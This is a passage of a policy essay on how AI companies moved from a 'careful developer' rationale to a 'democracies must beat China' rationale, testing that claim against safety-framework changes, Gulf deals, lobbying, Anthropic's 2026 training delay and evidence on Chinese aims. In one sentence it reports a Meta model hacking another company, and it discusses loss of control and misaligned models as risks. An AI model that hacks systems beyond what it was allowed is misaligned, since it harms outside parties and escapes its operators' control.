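The same statement fits a second reading much better, in which a system is democratic because a company in a democracy built it. Two of the statement's three guiding principles are to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" and to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. But the label then depends on the condition of American democracy. Hendrix quotes Marietje Schaake, a Stanford scholar and former member of the European Parliament, who accuses technology companies of supporting the Trump administration and so helping to unravel an international order based on law and democracy. Some European policymakers have begun to look for suppliers of their own.

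OpenAI's partnerships don't fit a third possible reading of the word, that it limits who may buy. About two weeks after launching the programme, OpenAI announced its first partnership under it, a large data-centre complex in the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. University of Technology Sydney (2025) describes a wider deal that month, in which Washington agreed to ship advanced chips to the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar in return for data centres built to American technology standards. It also mentions that OpenAI worked with G42, an Emirati AI company, on an Arabic-language model. The US government is no stricter about its own partners. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* reports that Qatar joined Pax Silica, the American-led coalition to secure the AI supply chain, within two days of Israel.

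OpenAI could defend such deals by arguing that a Gulf monarchy will buy AI from somebody, and that an American supplier can attach conditions that a Chinese one wouldn't. This is reasonable, but it is an argument for keeping the Gulf on the American side, and it would work equally well if the United States were not a democracy. The definition that best fits OpenAI's conduct is AI that an American company builds and the US government lets it sell.

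OpenAI's second example, preventing governments from amassing control, could still give the word some meaning if the company refused buyers on that ground. When Axios raised this in *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, answered that "we do want to make sure we're protecting individual freedoms", but named no condition that a government would have to meet. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, whom Hendrix quotes, sees real value in AI built for people in their own languages. But she points out that technology companies have struggled for two decades to protect human rights against government demands, and she expects AI to make this harder.

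### The same rival, conflicting requests

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg starts from a different fear, that a few companies, governments or AI systems will hold all the power. He proposes giving everyone a superintelligent assistant so that people and institutions check each other. He treats national leadership as one more balance to get right. He thinks even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable" and that any policy delaying American releases by a month could put the country's leadership at significant risk. But he allows that when American companies are more than a few months ahead, spending longer on new risks may produce safer results.

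Zuckerberg then writes that falling behind in AI would almost certainly be a larger and longer-lasting national security problem than "any specific issue we'll face in its development", a comparison the other texts mostly leave implicit. Elsewhere in the essay he considers whether humanity might lose control of AI. If loss of control counts as one of those issues, he treats it as less serious than falling behind, and he gives no argument for this. The timing was also awkward, because he published the essay days after a Meta model had hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) note in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

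Anthropic and Meta both want to keep chip controls but disagree about distillation. Anthropic calls China's use of it industrial espionage, while Zuckerberg defends the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" and says America cannot lead in open models if it restricts itself. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls chip controls misguided and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", according to Transformer. On safety rules, Altman told senators in 2025 that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him alongside similar talk of winning from both parties. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model.

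In each case the patriotic policy is also good for the company's business. OpenAI, which needs customers and sites for an enormous investment in data centres, asks for help with building and exporting. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which distillation copies and which Chinese competitors could undercut if they had more chips. Meta launched a family of open models on the same day as Zuckerberg's essay (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Rules against learning from other models would hinder the company. The Next Web describes Anthropic's position as both a safety argument and a competitive one, and adds that Amodei has rarely pretended otherwise.

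A policy that benefits a company can still be right. But if companies that agree on the threat can draw opposite conclusions about distillation or chip sales, the need to beat China doesn't settle those questions. When someone cites that need to justify a particular bill, a legislator should ask how the bill would help.

The companies' main texts from before and after 2024 show how the argument has moved.

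| Text | Feared builder | Feared harm | Request to government | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Any developer in a late, hurried race | AGI built without time for precautions | No specific request | A reason to stop competing and help a careful rival |
| Anthropic's *Core views*, 2023 | Companies or nations in a race, none named | Untrustworthy AI systems | No specific request | The reason for working at the frontier |
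| Altman's Washington Post article, 2024 | Authoritarian governments, chiefly China and Russia | Spying, cyberweapons, entrenched power | Security, infrastructure, export rules, global norms | Something a democratic lead makes possible |
| OpenAI for Countries, 2025 | Suppliers of authoritarian AI | Governments using AI to consolidate power | Coordination on exports and partnerships | Controls that grow with the models |
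| *2028*, by Anthropic | The Chinese Communist Party | Automated repression, military advantage | Tighter chip controls, action on distillation, export promotion | A benefit of a wide lead |
| Zuckerberg's essay for Meta, 2026 | Foreign rivals, and anyone who holds AI alone | Concentrated power, loss of American leadership | Faster building, chip controls, no delays to releases | A product of balanced power |

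The role of safety has changed the most. In the two early texts, safety is the reason for the company's strategy, and in OpenAI's case a reason to give up the lead. In most of the later texts, the lead is supposed to provide safety. The companies also began asking governments for much more, which is natural once the rival is a state, since a company can't impose export controls itself.

### Replaced or added

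OpenAI has largely replaced the old justification with the new one when it addresses governments. In 2015 Altman promised Musk that he would aggressively support regulation. In its 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, invoked it in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data. OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) argues for more energy by citing competition with China's "autocratic version" of AI and the ten nuclear reactors that Beijing had approved in a year. The company still shows some interest in cooperation. During Trump's summit in China in May 2026, Lehane said AI "transcends" traditional trade issues, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026). Altman later endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. But the newer texts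 contain nothing like the earlier promise to assist a careful rival.

Anthropic has added the new justification to the old one. It still describes itself as a careful company making a bet, and Amodei had already mentioned hostile adversaries in 2023. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China will jump ahead if America slows down "absolutely correct". He then said that democracies must somehow also protect themselves from the AI they build, though he admitted the attempt "may be futile". In a June 2026 essay, he called for a regulator modelled on the one for American aviation. Outside experts would test the largest models for the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three, and the government could block or reverse a release.

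Anthropic included none of these demands in the three requests it made in *2028*, published a month earlier. Someone who read only one of the two documents would learn half of the company's position. It matters which half a government acts on, because controls on China are easier to pass in Washington than controls on American companies.

Google stated the democratic mission briefly and said far less about it than OpenAI or Anthropic did, so "added" is the safest description for Google too.

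Meta is a different case because Zuckerberg never relied on the careful-company justification. He writes that he doesn't understand why anyone who expects AI to destroy most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. For Meta, the mission applies an old lobbying argument to AI, since Zuckerberg was citing China as a reason for lighter regulation long before 2024. When he testified to the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors.

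### Why the argument changed

Chinese progress explains part of the change, and it is the explanation the companies would prefer. It made the argument more prominent in 2025 but did not start it. DeepSeek's model prompted Amodei's essay and gave Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, a reason to praise the repeal of Biden's AI order. But Aschenbrenner, Altman and Amodei had all made the case for keeping democracies ahead months before that model appeared. Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which Altman cited in 2024, had been public since 2017.

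The improvement in American models explains more of the change. When AI could barely write a paragraph, which country had it first made little difference to world politics. Once people in the field expected AGI within a few years, and thought it might arrive suddenly, who owned it became a question of state power. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* dates this shift in American policy to 2021 and 2022, when a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed into a worry about China. By 2026 Anthropic could point to a concrete case, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws by itself. It argued that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure. This explanation suits Anthropic best, since it had predicted such abilities all along.

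Yet the government had adopted the idea before the companies made it central to their missions. The Biden administration imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Transformer traces the controls to a small group of officials with links to think tanks, some of which had received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes and close to Anthropic. Transformer discloses that the same foundation, since renamed, is its own main funder. So part of the China argument came from people who were worried about AI itself, and it fits that history that Amodei drew on RAND for the entente.

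This language also won support in Washington. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found what it calls "AI nationalism" in Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, a belief that American companies play a necessary part in promoting the country's values and interests. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that if you attach the word China to anything in Washington, "you can get it done". The language kept its appeal under a new president, although the policy changed. Biden's officials wanted to cut off China's chip supply before AGI arrived. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near and want the world to run on American technology. Rendall and colleagues point out that his administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a race that America must win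 at any cost.

Robert Wright, a journalist, tried to test whether commercial interest explains why AI companies stress competition with China. He reasoned that if companies stress China to win favours, those that stress it most should also ask for the most. In *Sam Altman Indicted by ChatGPT* (2025), he had ChatGPT rank OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's submissions on the AI Action Plan. OpenAI came first both for emphasis on beating China and for appeals for subsidies or looser rules, which included tax credits, liability protection and an end to separate state laws on AI. The result is suggestive at best, because Wright compared only three companies, relied on one chatbot's judgement, and found that second place didn't neatly match his prediction. He also thinks Amodei's hawkishness is more sincere than Altman's.

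The financial record is stronger evidence. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in the energy companies, chips and data centres that he said the free world needed. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign telling Californians that a 2024 bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". These investors and companies would all have lost money if the US government had stopped believing in the race, though they may still have believed in it themselves, and Aschenbrenner may simply have backed his own forecast.

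Commercial interest only partly explains why AI companies make this argument. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank that sells no AI models, also argues for a coalition of democracies, because not even the United States can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. Amodei has also asked for rules that would bind his own company, which is hard to explain as pure opportunism. The most plausible account is that rising capabilities made the question of who leads look urgent, and politics made competition with China the most effective argument in Washington. Business interests then shaped what each company asked for.

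Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's stronger conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage in which he argues that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. If he is right, the companies' second justification has hidden the problem they described in their first. Anthropic disagrees, and cites statements from both Beijing and Washington as evidence of a strategic contest. The story may still describe China correctly, even if it came from US-associated actors and suits American companies.

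The story of a race may also become truer with repetition. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story takes hold. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". One Chinese participant said this opening made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety measures.

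## How to tell whether the mission has changed what companies do

A company that wants democracies to reach AGI first will usually behave just like a company that only wants revenue. Both will build data centres, hire the best researchers, release strong models early and ask the government for cheaper power, so none of this is evidence of a mission. A better test is to look only at decisions that the two companies would make differently.

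The mission and Anthropic's interest in sales conflicted in September 2025, when the company stopped selling Claude to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Amodei later said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. A company interested only in sales would have kept those customers unless it saw them as a threat. Anthropic had reason to, because a customer can distil the model it pays for, so the ban also protected its product. Even so, evidence that the mission changed a company's behavior is seldom clearer than this.

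A company may also take an action that costs it money because it cares about safety, regardless of who leads in AI. Passing the test therefore may not show which of the company's two justifications explains the action.

### Which rival the safety rules mention

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they require for each kind of danger before they train or release a model. If fear of authoritarian states drove changes to these rules, a company would loosen them when a Chinese developer threatened to overtake it, but not when an American one did. A company seeking revenue would loosen them in either case, so the reasons companies give for changing their rules are useful evidence.

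OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI now rates a model "High" in biology if the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and it requires strong safeguards before releasing such a model. It rates a model "Critical" if the model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

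When it announced the revision, OpenAI said it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

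The clause refers to "another frontier AI developer" and doesn't mention any country. OpenAI seems to reason that withholding its own model prevents less harm if people can already get dangerous help from a rival's. This is reasonable for misuse but not for loss of control, because a misaligned model at one company doesn't make a misaligned model at another less dangerous. OpenAI's internal safety advisers also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever they judge whether safeguards are sufficient, so a careless rival could influence OpenAI's decisions even if nobody invokes the exception.

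Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed a commitment to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

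Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quotes an executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

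In this explanation, Anthropic refers to its rivals as other developers and names no country. The goal of keeping democracies ahead would have done little to justify the change anyway. If Anthropic had paused alone, OpenAI and Google would have continued, and the American lead over China would have shrunk by little more than the gap between Anthropic and the next American company. A unilateral pause mainly threatens Anthropic's own position. Losing that position would be serious if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, and it would also be serious for Anthropic's shareholders.

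Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. In place of the pause, Anthropic offered safety goals that it would publicly grade itself on, and risk reports every three to six months, which it aims to have outside experts review. It also promised to meet some of the industry-wide standards if it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same. This promise has some value because it could help end a race between careful companies, as OpenAI's Charter once promised to do, but the least careful developer can keep it from taking effect by not meeting the standards. Anthropic has since issued three further versions of the policy, the latest in May 2026.

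Google is the only one of the three that cited a contest between countries. When it withdrew its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, it wrote of a global competition for AI leadership that democracies should win. The pledge had little to do with the risk of losing control of AI, and withdrawing it opened a market in defence and intelligence work. A company devoted to a democratic lead might well arm its own government, but a company seeking revenue would want the same contracts, so we can't infer from the decision which motive Google had. Dropping the surveillance half of the pledge is harder to explain as a defence of democracy, because Google had only ruled out surveillance that violated international norms. Its new principles still refer to international law and human rights, though less specifically.

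The two companies that loosened rules on catastrophic risk did so because of other companies, even though both were telling governments that the great danger was China.

### Lobbying, Gulf money and chips

The test gives mostly weak results for lobbying and deals because what helps an American AI company usually also helps America's position in AI.

| Action | A company devoted to a democratic lead | A company seeking revenue | Does it tell them apart? |
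|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for power, tax credits and relief from state laws | Would ask for some of these | Would ask for all of them | Hardly |
| Paying for campaigns against state safety rules | Only if the rules endangered the lead | Yes | Only if the donors also back measures that cost them money |
| Building a data centre in a Gulf monarchy | Only with firm control of the hardware | Yes | It depends on the terms |
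| Taking investment from Gulf states | Reluctantly | Yes | No |
| Supporting chip controls | Yes | Yes, if Chinese rivals could undercut it | Partly |
| Refusing Chinese-owned customers | Yes | Only if it feared copying | Yes |

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. But the tax credits and looser rules it requested would have helped OpenAI whoever its rival was, so the mission doesn't explain those requests, though they may still be good policy. A legislator can test each request in such a document by ignoring the references to China and asking whether the company would still want it.

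*Mutually Assured Deregulation* also coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. OpenAI hasn't stated the belief that bluntly, but anyone who wants to drop a safety rule because of China needs something like it, and has to defend it for that particular rule.

OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch a political fund, partly in the name of beating China. A state law requiring safety tests might delay American developers by some weeks, while selling advanced chips to China could reduce their lead by far more. Donors who mainly feared Chinese superiority would therefore probably spend at least as much opposing chip sales as opposing state safety laws. Anyone who receives one of the fund's advertisements can check whether they do.

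Stargate UAE, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United Arab Emirates, is the deal that fits the mission least well. A company devoted to a democratic lead would hesitate to put a large amount of advanced computing power in an authoritarian state, which could later seize it or demand a say in its use. It might still go ahead to keep the country away from Chinese suppliers, while a company seeking revenue would go ahead because the Gulf has money and cheap energy. The contract terms would help show which motive drove the deal, particularly the terms on who controls the chips, who may use them and what happens if the host breaks the rules. If OpenAI had accepted less money in return for stricter terms, that would be good evidence that the mission influenced the deal.

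Anthropic had criticised projects of this kind, but later decided to seek Gulf investment too. In July 2025 WIRED reported on a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek money from the Emirates and Qatar, and that this would probably enrich dictators. He was unhappy about this, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He still opposed building large data centres in the region, because that would give authoritarian governments part of the AI supply chain, and he wanted the investment to be purely financial.

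The distinction is sensible. Investors who get a return but no control become richer, while a state with a large data centre on its soil gains some power over AI. A company that cared only about revenue would have no reason to draw this line, so the memo is some evidence that Amodei means what he says about authoritarian power. His reason for taking the money is more troubling. He argued that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital, but more money always helps with that, so an employee who accepts the argument will find it hard to say which investors it would exclude.

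Anthropic's support for chip controls is stronger evidence of the mission's influence than it first appears. In his November essay, Amodei backed three bills, which *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in these bills, since Chinese developers with fewer chips are weaker competitors. But Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that controlling the chip supply mattered, when Chinese models were no commercial threat to Claude. He has kept to this position although it sets him against Nvidia and the president. Anthropic also risked government business in its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, though in that case it was resisting its own government.

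### Anthropic slows down

The best evidence that a leading company will give something up came in November 2026. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns from an enormous quantity of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to make its weights, the learned settings that anyone would need to copy it, harder to steal. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), no particular incident prompted this decision. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

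At the same time, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this wait as experimental. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

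A company seeking revenue would not normally hold back new products and take so many people off the teams that make them. But the decision may also have commercial motives. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, and a company that has just raised $81 billion from the public may profit from looking careful. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since Nolan reports that rumours of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated that weekend. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, had offered another commercial motive in September, when he said that developers face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack (quoted in Garekar 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

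The delay may also have slowed Anthropic very little. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong, as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a trick like that. Outsiders cannot determine whether this happened, but independent evaluators inside the company might. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and has promised them roughly the same access as employees.

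If the delay is genuine, the careful-company justification explains most of it. The alignment work, the hiring changes and the pause in releases have more to do with the danger of Anthropic's own models than with the democratic mission. The security work also serves that mission, because a country that steals a model's weights catches up immediately. Six weeks spent preventing theft could protect the American lead better than six weeks of faster training.

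Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but less than a quarter of a six-month lead over China and about a ninth of a twelve-month one. By his figures, then, the competitive pressure on Anthropic against caution comes mostly from American companies.

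#### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the effects of Anthropic's six-week training delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The effect is small largely because Anthropic is continuing its research during the delay. Its staff can keep improving their methods and start training in January with a better plan than they had in November.

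The 14-day wait could matter more because it would apply repeatedly. If Anthropic kept it up while AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. They measure only the delay, not whether Anthropic used the time to make its models harder to steal or better aligned.

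The delay also looks small compared with Anthropic's pace. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated from internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. At double speed, even if Anthropic had stopped all work for six weeks, which it didn't, it would still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in about 92 weeks at the old rate.

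Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework set the threshold for this kind of acceleration at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. On 10 November the company said in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Anthropic's original policy required it to pause if it reached a new level of danger without adequate safeguards. Now it decides for itself whether to delay, for how long, and when it has done enough.

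Amodei also wants the law to require more than Anthropic does voluntarily. He proposes that every frontier developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland estimates that such a rule, applied generously from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both delays are shorter than the lead over China, which Amodei estimates at 6 to 12 months. If he is right, fear of China is no reason to prefer 14 days to 60. But a company that waited 60 days alone would give its American competitors a large advantage, so he wants a law.

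#### The case against Anthropic and its answer

Twelve days before Amodei's announcement, and a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main charge was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the organisers also cited the pause commitments that Anthropic dropped in February. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

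Anthropic's case rests on the Race to the Top and on its claim to have made commercial sacrifices for its mission. The November measures add weight to that claim but only partly address the main charge, since Anthropic still plans to use each new model to help build the next one after two weeks. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. He also objects that Anthropic's example draws rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices. That is a bad trade-off if, as he believes, even the best current practices are woefully inadequate.

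Anthropic has shown that a frontier developer can slow down by itself for six weeks and survive, so other developers can no longer say that competition makes any unilateral delay impossible. A director or employee can accept this without deciding whether Anthropic is "safe".

### The China argument against slowing down

In September 2026 Amodei's opponents used the democracies-first argument against him. His essay of 12 September asked the industry to slow down together under safety standards that democratic governments would coordinate, and called for negotiations with China. The next day, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also thought winning would help to address the risks. On 14 September Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy"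 against AI and data centres, adding that "the only one that is happy about it is China" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart*).

Trump and Amodei agree that the United States is ahead and should stay ahead. Amodei thinks developers can use the lead to work on safety, while Trump thinks any time spent that way helps China. The mission of reaching AGI first supports either view, because it doesn't specify how large a lead is enough. The companies had spent two years telling governments that the free world depended on American speed, which made it hard for them to object when Trump accepted that argument.

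Leavy (2026) made a more detailed case in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. He thinks a country can win in AI either by producing the open model everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. He argues that China already leads in open models, since people downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months. Amodei wants models to be tested before release and to have an owner who can withdraw them if something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw an open model that millions of people have copied.

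Leavy is right that these rules would be hard on open models. But downloads measure popularity, and a country can gain users without getting closer to AGI. His argument about superintelligence is also incomplete, because a country that slows down loses that race only if it uses up its whole lead. He also doesn't show that reaching superintelligence first would be a victory if its developers couldn't control it.

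Sacks instead accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to secure rules that would hold back newer competitors. He wrote that if the companies' unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, they should do so and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Anthropic's delay in November showed that a company could slow down without permission, but not that one company's restraint would be enough. Amodei had said in September that it wouldn't be.

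The administration's actions were less absolute than Trump's words. Garekar reports that in June 2026 it used export-control law to ban two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks, because it feared that people could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. It evidently thought this danger justified some lost time, despite the competition with China. Amodei also credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord that encouraged companies across the industry to admit embedded evaluators.

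In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers critics like Trump by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China, that it must balance the fear of China against the need for safety, and that it is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The last point depends on his estimate that the lead is 6 to 12 months.

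## How to check whether China is racing and how far behind it is

In his answer to Trump, Amodei assumes that China is close enough to be dangerous but far enough behind to leave time for safety work. The phrase "the AI race" is too vague to test this assumption, because it doesn't specify who is competing, what they want, or how many months separate them. The competitors could be two governments, two armed forces or a dozen companies. They could want AGI, wide use of AI across the economy, military strength, or a chip supply that no foreign government can cut off.

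A country can lead on one measure of AI progress and trail on another. Bauschard imagines an American model solving the hardest mathematics problem while China runs AI in more factories, hospitals and government offices. He would judge a lead by what it lets one side do to the other, whether it works outside a benchmark, and whether it will outlast the next model release. The companies' mission depends on the narrower claim that someone in China is on course to build AGI and could plausibly do so before the United States or soon after.

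### What China is trying to get

In *2028*, Anthropic bases its view of Chinese ambitions largely on spending and military purchases. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. The People's Liberation Army buys commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and help with cyberattacks. Its strategists hope AI will let it catch up with and then surpass the American military. Xi Jinping has long wanted China to lead in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites his order at an October 2018 study session to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies".

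This evidence is good, but most of it isn't about AGI. Anthropic points out that Beijing started its main chip programmes years before the United States restricted chip sales. Few people in any government expected AGI soon at that time, so the programmes are better evidence that China wants its own chips than that it is racing to AGI. The army's purchases show that it wants to use existing models. Beijing's AI+ Initiative, which Anthropic also cites, is a plan to spread AI through the economy and the state.

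Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, thinks US-associated actors constructed most of the race story. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he argues that Chinese strategy puts long-term development first while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. He still finds it plausible, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, that AI could one day let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He disagrees with Anthropic about whether Beijing is acting on that idea. The plainest official call to act on it came from Washington, where, according to Rendall and colleagues, a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024 to acquire AGI.

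Some Chinese companies want AGI. *The three main doctrines* cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive has made it the company's primary objective. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that if he slacked off or sabotaged training, other companies' models would still develop and end his career anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he concluded, as translated in Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). He is describing a race between companies, and his personal stake in it is his job writing software for AI chips.

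But he also makes a national, or at least anti-American, version of the argument. He wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and that he stays at DeepSeek because it gives its models away. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent. The engineer's argument has the same structure as the careful-company justification, with Anthropic as the worse builder. This is only one blog post, but sympathetic coverage in the Chinese press, including a state-owned outlet, suggests that his view isn't eccentric.

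Two days after Amodei's September essay, China's commerce ministry presented it as fresh evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, also interviewed three Chinese researchers. In its article, republished by People's Daily Online as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang pointed to a contradiction. Amodei says that pacing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation, yet he wants restrictions on chips and models that would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei was protecting Anthropic from Chinese open models.

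Xiang has found a real difficulty in Amodei's plan, but the reply reveals little about China's intentions, because a government would object to chip restrictions whether it was secretly racing or only wanted better factories. It may be more informative that the people quoted seem to have little belief in the prize. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, told the paper that technology companies gain from making AI look more powerful and dangerous than it is. Zhang met similar disbelief in private when she explained Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese attendee at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, who found it almost too simple to be true.

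Rendall and colleagues looked for secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race and found nothing close to that level. They add that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". Since then, on 16 October 2026, Beijing has proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and that the commerce ministry expects most AI technology to stay freely exportable. A country hiding a crash programme would probably write a stricter rule, but the draft weakens any claim that China treats AI as an ordinary export.

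The evidence indicates that China is competing hard in chips, military uses and everyday adoption, and that some of its companies want to build AGI. It doesn't show that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI. Anthropic could answer that the state doesn't need to race, because the Communist Party has power over Chinese companies and could take control of whatever they build. That is a serious point, and it means the mission still has a rationale if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right. But it would make China a close follower, and staying ahead of a close follower takes less speed than beating a state that is racing to build AGI.

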